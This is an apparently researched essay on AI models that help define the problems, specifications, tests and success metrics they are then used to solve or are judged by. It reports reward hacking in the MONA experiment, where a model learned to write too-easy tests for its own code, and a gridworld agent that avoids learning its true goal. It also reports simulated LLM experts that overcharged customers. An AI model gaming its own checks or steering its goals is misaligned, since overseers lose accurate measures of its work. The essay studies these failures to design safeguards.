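# When AI systems help define the problems they are then used to solve

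## What it means for an AI system to define its own problem

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that involves finding out what a system is for and describing it precisely enough for someone to build it. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Analysts interviewed users, wrote up what they heard, and agreed with the client on how to tell whether the finished system worked. Large language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code in response to instructions) now do a growing share of this work. They summarise what people ask for, draft requirements, write specifications and tests, and propose metrics for judging the results. Often the same model, or a closely related one, then builds the system, runs as part of it, or takes the tests.

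We use "definition loop" to mean that an AI system helps write a problem statement, or its measure of success, and people then use or judge the system on that basis. Does the loop hide mistakes in the problem statement, since all the later work is consistent with it? If so, which ways of separating the roles of defining and solving the problem help?

### From a need to a verdict

A project starts with people who lack or want something. A needs assessment is a study of what they lack, done before anyone chooses a remedy. It should lead to a requirement, which is what the people affected need to be true once the work is done. A specification is the written statement of what a system must do, and it may or may not capture the requirement. Builders then produce a solution to match the specification. Finally, someone judges whether the solution worked, using a quantity called the success metric.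 The order is rarely this neat. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, recommends describing the problem separately from the solution but concedes that hardly anyone fully manages it, because building a system changes what people want from it.

Models now work at each of these steps. For identifying needs, the British government built Consult, a tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The announcement puts Consult's agreement with at least one of two expert groups at almost 83%, compared with 55% between the groups themselves. That comparison favors Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than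 matching one. A fairer comparison uses the F1 score, a measure of overlap on which 1 is perfect. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. The government plans to offer the tool to all departments in 2027, according to its *Consult* (2026).

Sorting answers into themes is easiest when someone has already listed the themes. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) gave 46 models 150 invented interview transcripts in which refugees answered a question about needs that aid had not yet met. Each model had to assign the main need to a fixed category such as food, medical treatment or physical safety. Several models matched experienced human coders overall. The models varied more on needs that a speaker only hinted at, and on needs outside the categories. This unreliability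 is a problem because an aid agency runs a needs assessment partly to learn about needs it had not thought of.

In *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE*, Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who write requirements for a living. Of those who answered, 66% had used generative AI for specification and 39% for validation, which includes checking requirements against what stakeholders need. The sample was small (about 130 people started the survey and 57 finished it) and mostly European. The answers date from November 2024 to March 2025, so current use is probably higher. Respondents also used AI to write acceptance criteria, the conditions a system must meet before the client accepts it, though some found the results dubious.

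Public bodies do similar things when they buy software. Executive Gov (2025), a trade publication, reported that the US State Department was looking for AI tools to write requirements and statements of work. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reported that a city employee asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would favour one vendor. AI can also be used later, when someone decides whether the work succeeded. The United Nations Population Fund reported in 2026 that it had used AI to help identify findings in an evaluation of its own humanitarian work.

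Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, reviewed work published since 2020 and found projects that used models to generate user stories, safety goals, formal specifications and tests. Most of those projects ended with the generated document and did not study what someone built from it. The few that joined several steps had to deal with cascading errors, because one step's imperfect output becomes the next step's input.

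### What a specification has to guarantee

The standard account of how these pieces fit together comes from two computer scientists, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who published it in January 1997 as "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". As Zave recalls, the two had found that they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic matters better, including what it means to refine a requirement. Their answer needs four letters. R is the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the system will run, and P the program. In the notation of Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a correct development satisfies two conditions:

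S ∧ W ⊨ R

P ⊨ S

The sign ∧ means "and". The sign ⊨ means "guarantees": whenever the left side holds, the right side does too. In words, the specification together with the assumptions about the world must guarantee the requirement, and the program must satisfy the specification.

W is needed because requirements concern the world, and a machine can detect only a little of it. In Easterbrook's example, only authorised people may enter a building. A lock can't detect authority but can detect a password, so the specification is that the door unlocks when someone types a valid one. Using a password to establish authority assumes that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may be true in an office, but it is false in a care home where residents share passwords because they keep forgetting them. The lock there meets its specification, but the building is no longer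 secure.

*A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), describes a more serious case, taken from Jackson. An aircraft should be able to engage reverse thrust if, and only if, it is moving on the runway. The control system could not detect this directly, so its specification allowed reverse thrust only when sensors picked up pulses from turning wheels. The designers had assumed that an aircraft moving on a runway has turning wheels. One aircraft landed on a wet runway and slid on the water without its wheels turning. The pilot tried to engage reverse thrust, but the system blocked it and the aircraft overran the runway. The software would have passed any test that sent it wheel pulses and then checked for reverse thrust.

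Together, the two conditions imply that the program meets the requirement in a world where W is true. But R appears only in the first condition, so a tester needs only the program and the specification to check P against S. Swapping R for a different requirement would change none of the test results. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that S captures R. A tester may notice that a specification looks odd, but only by using knowledge of R from somewhere else.

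A mismatch between the requirement (R) and the written specification (S) is a specification error, even if the system meets the specification perfectly. Sion and April call this mismatch the requirement gap and distinguish it from three others: the conformance gap between S and the program (P), the evaluation gap between the tests a builder can see and the full specification, and the model gap between W and the conditions the software meets in use. Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. They propose hiding the checker's tests from the builder to address the evaluation gap. They do not claim to close the requirement and model gaps, which they leave to human approval and evidence from the running system.

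An error can also enter when someone writes R down, because people work from that written account rather than from R itself. Easterbrook therefore distinguishes verification, which includes checking that the specification satisfies the stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether anyone found the right requirements and the right facts about the world. Even a mathematical proof that the specification satisfies the requirements covers only the written version of R, which a model may have written in the definition loop.

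### An invented example: the housing office

Suppose a housing office gives a model a year of emails and call records and asks it what tenants need. The model reports that tenants wait too long for replies. It proposes a chatbot and picks "enquiries closed without staff" as the success metric. The office installs a chatbot that runs on the same model. The next month, 900 of 1,000 enquiries close without staff, a score of 90%.

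Most of those tenants had written about repairs that nobody had done. They now learn within seconds that their repair is in the queue, and the repair still does not happen. In Zave and Jackson's terms:

- R, the requirement: the office does the repairs that tenants report.
- S, the specification: the system answers enquiries at once and closes them without staff wherever it can.
- W, the assumption about the world: a tenant whose enquiry closes has got what they wrote in for.
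- P, the program: the chatbot.

P does well against S, but W is false in the same way as the assumption about aircraft wheels, and without W, fast replies don't show that boilers are being mended. The metric can even improve as the repair service gets worse. A tenant with a leaking pipe who writes three times because no plumber comes adds three closed enquiries to the total. A count of outstanding repairs would have exposed the mistake quickly, but the problem statement gave nobody a reason to count them.

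A human consultant selling chatbots could have made the same diagnosis, recommended the same product and chosen the same favorable metric. The loop is distinctive because one model did all three, so no one with a different picture of the tenants' lives was involved between the complaint and the score. The example shows only that such mistakes can happen while every check passes. Theory and experiment are needed to determine whether this arrangement makes them more common or harder to see.

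### Within a task, in a decision to deploy, and in evaluation

The definition loop takes three forms, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

In the narrowest form, a model writes the specification or the tests for a single task and then writes the program. This is now an ordinary way to make software. In spec-driven development, a programmer describes a feature to a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs by itself), and the agent drafts a specification and builds from it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, 92% of them first added in 2026. The paper also draws on interviews with 21 practitioners. Agents drafted most of their specifications and wrote most of the tests that people used to check the code.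 Most interviewees who used such tools but had not built one read the specifications only in part or handed the review to another agent. The interviewees were volunteers and enthusiasts, so their accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

Programmers in this position still have one real point of control, which is the specification. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a guide to writing specifications for agents, describes it as the one artifact people can review before any code exists. It also warns that agents fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions and often fail to recognise that information is missing. One team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. An agent that also drafts the specification can fill such gaps before a person has noticed that there was a decision to make.

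*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a project that shows how far the loop can run by itself. An agent wrote a specification and refined it against the code in 14 cycles. After the build, 17 more cycles checked the program against the frozen specification. The 31 cycles led to fixes for 201 defects before a person ran the program. This checking was probably useful, but as described, it only compared the specification with code, so a wrong idea of what users wanted could have gone undetected throughout.

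The second form arises in deployment decisions, when a model drafts the needs assessment or requirements for a system like itself, as in the housing office example. Parts of this process already exist in public purchasing. An article from DVIDS, a US military news service, suggests using AI tools both to draft the statement of work and to help evaluate and select bids. It advises that a draft be 70–90% complete before a contracting professional scrutinizes it. If some bids offer AI products, a model could help define the purchase and also be part of what is bought. The Bellingham case covers only the requirements step, and the slant there came from the employee's instructions. Few public records cover the whole sequence, from a model describing a need to a similar model being used to meet it.

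The third form is evaluation, in which a model writes the benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or the rubric (a list of scoring criteria) used to score it. A model may write only part of the test. Marston and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, write their refugee transcripts, to avoid using real refugees' words without consent. The researchers set the main need, style and length of each transcript, and human coders who took no part in writing the models' instructions produced the answer key.

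### Degrees of sameness

"The same AI" can mean several things, and the differences matter when trying to separate the roles. The closest case is a single running conversation, where the model that judges the work has everything the author wrote in its context, including each early assumption, and treats that text as background. A fresh conversation with the same model removes the text, but the model's training is unchanged, so it may repeat a misreading it is prone to. A large and a small model from the same family are different programs, but they may have much of their training in common; Breaux and Singhal describe distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a small one. Even two quite distinct models from the same company may share data and methods, and the company has an interest in how both look.

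Sion and April name the two separations that experiments usually test. Context independence means that the checker has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, though it may be the same model. Model independence means that the checker is a different model, usually from another company. They add two conditions from older engineering standards, which require that the checking organisation not answer to the builders or depend on them for money. For AI agents, this means that the builder's process must not start, configure or stop the checker, and the checker must gain nothing from the builder's success.

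All of these describe how the checker relates to the builder, but not how it relates to the people with the need. The housing office could hire a rival company's model, in a fresh conversation, to audit its chatbot. But if the office gives the auditor the existing specification and asks for the share of enquiries closed without staff, the auditor will go through the same 1,000 enquiries and independently reach the same 90%.

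## Why a mistake in the problem statement can go unnoticed: the theoretical arguments

The rival auditor in the housing office example had nothing to gain from praising the chatbot, but it repeated the mistake because it worked from the same document. This is a shared blind spot, a mistake that author and checker both make though neither benefits from it. A mistake in a problem statement can also survive because of optimisation pressure or deliberate steering. Optimisation pressure exists when training, or repeated selection by results, favours problem statements that are easy to satisfy, even if nobody wants that. Deliberate steering happens when whoever writes the statement chooses it for their own gain. Someone who sees only the score of 90% can't tell which of the three causes produced it, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

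### When the program and its tests share a misreading

Suppose a specification requires the housing office to answer every tenant within two days. The people who wrote it meant calendar days, but a model takes it to mean working days. The model writes a program that answers a Friday message on Tuesday and a test that expects an answer by Tuesday, so the test passes.

Sion and April describe a general pattern in which a builder forms an interpretation of the specification, derives both the program and the tests from it, and revises until the two agree. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and the tests share the mistake, so their agreement doesn't reveal it. More tests don't help, because they come from the same interpretation. Engineers call it a common-mode error when two things that should check each other fail together. It can happen even when the builder is careful and under no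 pressure to pass the tests.

A second reader who writes tests from the specification, without seeing the builder's work, might catch the mistake. Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Say the builder misreads 10% of its tasks. If it also writes the tests, all of those misreadings pass. The second reader is no genius: in 60% of the cases where the builder is wrong, the second reader is wrong too. But there are many ways to misread a sentence, and when both are wrong they make the same mistake only 25% of the time. If someone notices every disagreement, only the identical mistakes get through:

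0.10 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.015

So a misreading goes undetected in 1.5% of tasks, compared with 10% when the builder checks its own work. The second reader misreads most of the difficult cases too, but it still exposes 85% of the builder's mistakes because its misreadings usually differ from the builder's.

The benefit shrinks as errors become more correlated. The table keeps the builder's error rate at 10% and varies the other two numbers.

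| Second reader is also wrong in | Same mistake 25% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the builder's errors | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 3% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 2.25% | 4.5% | 8.1% |

The top row shows the results if the two readers' errors are unrelated, assuming the second reader also misreads 10% of all tasks. In the bottom right corner, the second reader adds very little.

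Two models can make the same errors because they share training or because the tasks themselves are misleading. Sion and April expect two copies of a model to share some errors for the first reason. To illustrate the second, suppose one task in six has misleading wording, and each model, working alone, misreads 60% of those tasks and none of the others. Each is then wrong on 10% of all tasks, but the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is. Replacing the second with another company's model would not help if the same wording misled it as often, but clearer wording would help both. People have this problem too. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways.

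The calculation also optimistically assumes that someone notices every disagreement. A test reveals a disagreement only if it covers the disputed point. For example, a test must include a weekend to reveal the two-day misreading. Sion and April add that even a builder with the right interpretation tests only the behaviour it thought of. If half of the disagreements in the original example go unnoticed, the share of undetected misreadings rises from 1.5% to 5.75%.

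Noticing a disagreement doesn't settle it either. Suppose again that the second reader misreads 10% of tasks overall. In 1,000 tasks the two readers disagree 125 times. In 40 of these only the builder is wrong, and in another 40 only the second reader is wrong. In the remaining 45 both are wrong in different ways, so choosing between their readings can't give the right answer. Someone has to go back to the people who wrote the specification.

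Those people may also be wrong, and the arithmetic doesn't cover that case because it counts only misreadings of the specification. When the specification itself is wrong, as it was for the housing office's auditor, both readers make the same error. The 60% and the 25% each become 100%, and the checker removes no errors. Catching this kind of error takes a different source of information, such as the tenants or the repair records, rather than another reader of the same specification.

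### Learning a goal while pursuing it

A shared blind spot is as likely to make a task harder as easier, while optimisation pressure pushes towards goals that are easy to reach.

The clearest theory of this comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system (the agent) by giving it numerical rewards according to a rule called the reward function. A good reward function is hard to write, so developers often have the agent learn it from people's answers or ratings. Usually the agent learns the function first and then tries to maximise its reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that does both at once. Its final reward depends on which function it learns, so it can get more reward by learning one that is easy to satisfy.

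Their running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be, with that parent's answer being final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. Whether the child is learning the answer or choosing it depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose first that the parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that the child's question can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Let G be a reward function, μ a possible environment, and h the complete history of what the agent did and observed. A process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule P(G | μ), depending only on the environment, for which

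P(G | h) = Σ P(G | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The history enters only through the last term, as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can pick a career by picking a parent. This process is riggable. A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. (A policy is a way of choosing actions.)

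In a less obvious case between these, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds in a looser sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward function and therefore the same best policy.

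An agent can still manipulate a process that is unriggable. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it may swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a one-half chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

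A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point, whichever career the child ends up in. The child still asks her, for a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, since asking the father leads to medicine and a reward of 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker's reward function (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). The child gives up a point in order to adopt the reward function that gives higher rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never does this when the process is unriggable, and that every riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

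One result from their gridworld experiment is closer to a needs assessment. A simulated agent can walk to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and it can first visit a parent to ask which career to pursue. Each turn costs 0.1. In one version, both parents will say "doctor", and the agent knows this. But until it asks one of them, its reward function stays at half banker and half doctor. So it learns not to ask and goes straight to the money, for a nominal score of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which is the correct one, it earns −0.1. An agent that acted on the answer it already knew would have earned 0.9.

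Like the agent in the theory, a language model that drafts requirements affects how people will judge later work. But the agent also knows how its actions affect what it will learn, and it chooses whatever maximises its eventual reward. A model that writes a needs assessment for the housing office receives no reward when the chatbot later scores 90%, unless a developer trains it on that score. The theorems therefore give reason to expect easy requirements only if something connects the draft to the later score.

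In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another model rewarded it for tests that were valid and correct, regardless of how well they covered the problem. It then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also shapes how the model writes tests, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. In some sets, every test had the same right answer. The model's measured reward rose, while its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back.

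Farquhar and colleagues then kept the same rewards but trained each step only on its own reward, so the model was no longer trained to write things in the first step that would raise its reward in the second. Measured reward was lower, but performance on the held-back tests was better. The comparison isolates the effect of optimisation pressure well, since both versions began with the same model and the same imperfect supervision. It is less informative about ordinary use, partly because the model was already good at these problems. The researchers therefore instructed it to act as a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution, so that training had room to improve it. They believe this subtly affected what it learned. The model is also old by current standards.

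Selection might have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a council tries twenty prompts for drafting needs assessments and keeps the one whose projects report the most success. Prompts that produce lenient metrics have an advantage, and the council may never read the metrics closely enough to notice. Adding a checker from another company would not remove that advantage if the council also chose the checker because the projects it approved had high success rates.

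The safeguard is to prevent the AI system from influencing the goal it is given. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate one way to do this with an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect that goal, but an agent told to pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write the goal itself. An agent told to pursue what the envelope would have contained if nobody had turned the agent on can't affect the goal either. The housing office could do something similar by asking tenants how they would judge an improvement, and recording their answers, before a model drafts anything, though it would still need to ask the right tenants and understand them.

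### The expert who both diagnoses and treats

Deliberate steering is an old worry about human experts. A driver whose car has broken down doesn't know whether it needs oil or a new engine, and has to ask a mechanic who sells both. Economists call such services credence goods, a category introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) attributes the problem to two conditions. The seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, and it is cheaper for one party to do both the diagnosis and the work. An AI supplier that assesses an organisation's needs and then sells it a system fits this description whenever the buyer can't judge the assessment.

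*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the standard model. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive one fixes either. The expert finds out which problem it is and can then cheat in three ways: giving the cheap treatment for a major problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive treatment for a minor one (overtreatment), or giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one (overcharging). The customer can detect only undertreatment from the result, because the other two still fix the problem.

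Overtreatment needs fairly specific conditions. The customer must be able to verify which treatment the expert provided. Otherwise a dishonest expert would earn more by charging for the expensive treatment and providing the cheaper one. The expert must also earn a larger margin on the expensive treatment. Suppose the treatments cost the expert 2 and 6. At prices of 3 and 7, the margin is 1 on each, and the expert has no reason to lie. At prices of 3 and 8, the margins are 1 and 2, and a self-interested expert sells everyone the expensive treatment.

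Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can remove this temptation. Customers who know the costs can work out from the prices which experts have a reason to cheat and avoid those experts, so experts do best by setting the same margin on each treatment. The result holds only if customers are alike, stay with the expert who diagnosed them, and can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable for undertreatment. If they can hold the expert liable but cannot verify the treatment, a single price for both treatments removes the temptation instead. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that unequal information alone cannot explain cheating. Overtreatment returns, for example, when an expert with market power can offer different deals to customers with different risks.

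Chiu and Karni reach the more pessimistic conclusion that no equilibrium is free of fraud in their model of competing repair shops. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the models make different assumptions. Chiu and Karni's shops charge by the hour and pay the same running costs whether or not anyone is working, so every unnecessary hour is profit. The margins are unequal from the start, and competition over the hourly price doesn't equalise them. Their customers also differ in patience and in how burdensome they find a second opinion.

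The margins of an AI supplier look more like Chiu and Karni's. A company that sells chatbots earns something when the diagnosis is "slow replies" and nothing when it is "too few plumbers". It can't equalise those margins by adjusting its prices, because it doesn't sell plumbers. The definition loop also removes a protection that the car owner has, since a car that still won't start exposes undertreatment. In the housing office example, the tenants can see that nobody has mended their boilers, but the office pays the bill and looks at a metric that came with the treatment. The office can therefore be undertreated and still be satisfied, because the expert who treats the problem also decides what counts as "fixed".

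Unlike the supplier, the model keeps no profits, but it can behave as if it had a similar incentive. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates credence goods markets in which GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, plays both experts and customers. In one-off markets where experts could choose any treatment and any price, an expert with no stated objective always chose the cheap treatment and the high price, exactly as an expert told to maximise its own payoff did. When the prompt told the expert to maximise the combined payoff of expert and customer, the cheating almost disappeared. However, the experts then charged so little that they lost money, which a real supplier could not sustain.

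So a model can behave as if it had an incentive, though the simulation made this easy. The instructions listed everyone's payoffs and asked the model to find a strategy for a game, which naturally suggests that a player should earn as much as possible. A request to assess tenants' needs contains no payoff table. The model's behavior also depended heavily on a single sentence in the prompt, and that finding may apply more widely. If a supplier writes the instructions for the model that assesses needs, the supplier's incentives can influence the assessment through those instructions, whatever the model's own tendencies.

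The simulated customers also did badly. They looked for low prices and did not work out from the margins which experts had a reason to cheat. In one set of markets with self-interested experts, customers could recognise each expert over 16 rounds and so could have avoided those who cheated them. The four customers together earned 55 on average, but would have had about 102 if they had never bought anything. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's reassuring result depends on customers inferring experts' incentives from prices, which a model buying on someone's behalf may fail to do.

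Economic theory offers some support for dividing the work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point to the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which stops doctors from profiting by prescribing more drugs. Bester and Dahm (2014) study a case in which nobody can observe how hard the expert worked on the diagnosis and only the customer knows whether a cheap treatment failed. They find that the best possible outcome is always achievable if one agent diagnoses and another treats. With a single agent, that outcome becomes harder to achieve as the loss from waiting for a second treatment grows.

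Protection against steering depends on who gains from the answer. An auditor from another company offers little protection if it also hopes to sell chatbots, but a second copy of the same model might be adequate if nobody involved profits from the answer. A buyer could pay a fixed fee for the needs assessment and bar the assessor from supplying the solution.

An organisation could also test for steering directly by running the same needs assessment twice, telling the model in one run that its own developer will supply whatever it recommends and in the other that the developer can't bid. If the diagnosis changes, that suggests steering. If it stays the same and is wrong both times, the cause is more likely to be a blind spot or a habit from training. The direction of the errors over many assessments could help tell those two apart. Blind spots should make some problems look harder than they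 are and others easier, while optimisation pressure in training should mostly make them look easier. These tests wouldn't be conclusive, because a model might have learned to favour AI remedies from enthusiastic text about AI, with no gain to anyone.

### The case against separating the roles

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that planners can't first define a social problem and then solve it, because the information needed to understand the problem depends on their ideas for solving it. They called such problems "wicked". For example, if poverty comes from a weak regional economy, the problem includes tax and investment, but if it comes from a lack of skills, the problem includes schools. A planner can't list everything worth knowing about poverty without already having possible remedies in mind, and each remedy raises new questions.

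Later researchers found something similar in the design of ordinary objects. In the 1990s, Mary Lou Maher and colleagues modelled design as two linked searches, one through possible problems and one through possible solutions, in which each changes the other. For *Creativity in the design process* (2001), Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross observed nine experienced industrial designers working on a litter system for Dutch trains. Designers thought of collecting newspapers separately from other rubbish, and this partial solution changed how they understood the task. The newspapers became important once the designers had a possible bin for them, so overlooking them when first defining the problem was not carelessness.

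On this view, strict separation discards knowledge just when that knowledge is most useful. The analyst writes the requirements without having tried to build anything, and the builder, who has tried, lacks the authority to change them. Each handover also loses whatever nobody wrote down. At the housing office, for example, running a chatbot for a week and reading the conversations might have been the fastest way to discover that tenants were writing about undone repairs. An independent analyst with a year of emails had more data but less reason to look at it that way.

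Economists have also found that separating diagnosis from treatment can be costly. Darby and Karni remarked that once a mechanic has opened a transmission to see what is wrong, it is easier to repair it than to put it back together and take the car elsewhere. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that this applies to surgery but much less to prescribing drugs, so the cost of separation depends on the type of work. Separation can also weaken the diagnosis. In *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007), experts compete with cheaper sellers who can't diagnose anything. Customers can take an expert's advice and buy from a discounter, which gives experts a reason to withhold advice. A company that could sell needs assessments and nothing else would have to earn enough from them to do them properly.

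The theory of riggable learning supports the same conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make it unriggable, people must settle a great deal in advance, which Rittel and Webber argue is impossible for the problems that matter most. An organisation that insisted on an unriggable problem statement might preserve its initial misunderstanding of the problem.

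This argument strongly supports being willing to revise the problem statement after work starts, but it gives weaker support to letting one party both revise the statement and judge whether the revision improved it. Dorst and Cross's designers learned from something that did not fit their first idea of the task. The housing office's metric hid such a misfit by counting repeat complaints as successes. A builder can learn from an attempted solution only if they can tell failure from success. Rittel and Webber also held that many parties are entitled to judge a solution to a wicked problem and that none of them can settle the matter alone. That is hard to reconcile with letting a model draft the problem statement, propose the remedy and choose the metric.

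The drawbacks of separation also depend on the cause it addresses. The checker needs information that the builder did not use to reduce shared blind spots, but the two can still talk afterwards. Permanently hiding the builder's reasoning would deprive the checker of what the builder learned. To reduce optimisation pressure, the final score must not influence how the model drafts the measure, but people can still read the results and change the measure themselves. The main step against steering is to ensure that the assessor does not gain from the remedy, which need not restrict what anyone knows.

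Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change as work proceeds. The housing office could let the model that runs the chatbot propose new problem statements based on the conversations, but require tenants or their representatives to approve them, and keep publishing the old measures alongside the new ones. If the model proposed counting closed enquiries instead of outstanding repairs, the tenants could refuse, and even if they agreed, the office would still publish the number of outstanding repairs every month.

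## Experiments on programs and tests written by the same model

Shared blind spots are the easiest of the three causes to study experimentally, because researchers can keep a second set of tests hidden from the model. If a program passes the model's own tests and fails the hidden ones, the model's tests missed something. Most of these experiments cover the narrowest form of the definition loop, a single programming task. They start from a written request, so they can't show whether anyone needed the program.

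### One line in the test-writer's instructions

Programmers often have a model write tests for a piece of code and then repair the code until it passes. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) asked whether this works because of the number of tests or the information in them.

In the experiment, a model writes a small Python function from a short request, called a ticket. Another model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, then writes a fixed number of tests without seeing the code. In one condition, the researchers give it the specification as a list of about five rules and ask for one test per rule. In the other, they withhold the rules but tell it to cover invalid inputs, errors and boundary values. A model then repairs the code using the failed tests, and the researchers check whether the final version is correct with a hidden test suite they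 wrote by hand.

One of the functions, `parse_range`, expands a range of whole numbers into a list. According to the ticket, "3-6" should become [3, 4, 5, 6] and "7" should become [7]. One model wrote code that splits the text at the hyphen and counts up from the first number to the second. This handles everything in the ticket. But given "5-1" it returns an empty list, and given "1-2-3" it ignores the last number and returns [1, 2]. Any software that relied on the function would continue with the wrong list, without warning.

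The specification has five rules:

- "a-b" gives every number from a to b, in ascending order.
- A single number gives a list containing that number.
- A range that runs backwards raises an error.
- Malformed text raises an error.
- Empty text raises an error.

The ticket covers only the first two rules. A test-writer with the third rule can test that the backwards range "5-1" gives an error. The faulty code fails that test, which shows the repairing model what to fix. A test-writer with only the ticket must think of trying a backwards range and decide what the result should be. An error, an empty list, or the numbers 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 would all be reasonable. If it chooses the empty list, the faulty code passes.

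On the eight main functions, the final code was correct 100% of the time with the specification and 62% without it. The gap was 38 points for each of three Claude models that wrote the code, although the condition without the specification allowed an extra round of repairs. Haeri and Ghelichi also varied the test-writer's instructions on 30 faulty drafts to see what made the difference:

| What the test-writer had | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
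|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 |
| The ticket, and twice as many tests | 3 |
| The ticket, and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The ticket, and an instruction to test invalid inputs and boundaries | 18 |
| The ticket, and the specification as a plain paragraph | 27 |
| The ticket, and the specification as rules with one test each | 30 |

Planning without the specification barely helped, while a plain paragraph of specification helped almost as much as the list of rules. Haeri and Ghelichi call this grounding, which means taking a test's expected results from a source outside the model.

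Grounding also reduced false alarms. On three trickier functions, the ungrounded tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks and the grounded tests in none. One of these functions turns positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names. All three sets of tests written without the specification expected an error for zero, but the researchers' reference version returns an empty string. An error seems just as sensible, and the test-writer had no way to tell which the researchers wanted.

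The gap remained when one model wrote the code, the tests and the repairs. On 12 functions, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex finished with correct code 72% of the time without the specification and 100% with it. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 72% and 92%.

### How far the result reaches

The same two researchers wrote the tickets, the rules and the hidden tests, and they chose tickets that left out important cases, which makes a large effect less surprising. They therefore added six tasks whose rules came from published standards, such as the formats for internet addresses and ISBNs. Grounded tests caught 100% of the faulty drafts and ungrounded tests caught 32%. Combining eight ungrounded test suites raised the ungrounded share to only 52%, because the test-writer kept trying the same obvious cases.

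A specification helps when it contains something that the ticket lacks, and grounding made no difference on algorithmic tasks that were already well specified. On eight algorithmic functions, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid drafts, so there was nothing to catch. On 24 problems from HumanEval, a public programming benchmark, 22 of 360 drafts were faulty. The grounded tests caught 13 of these and the ungrounded tests caught 14.

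The size of the benefit also varies, and the experiment does not show why. When Haeri and Ghelichi used Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a different service, it caught all 30 faulty drafts without the specification, compared with 18 through the original service. Across six test-writing models on the second service, the specification's advantage in catching faults ranged from 0 to 50 points. The evidence that the specification helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps by 38 points.

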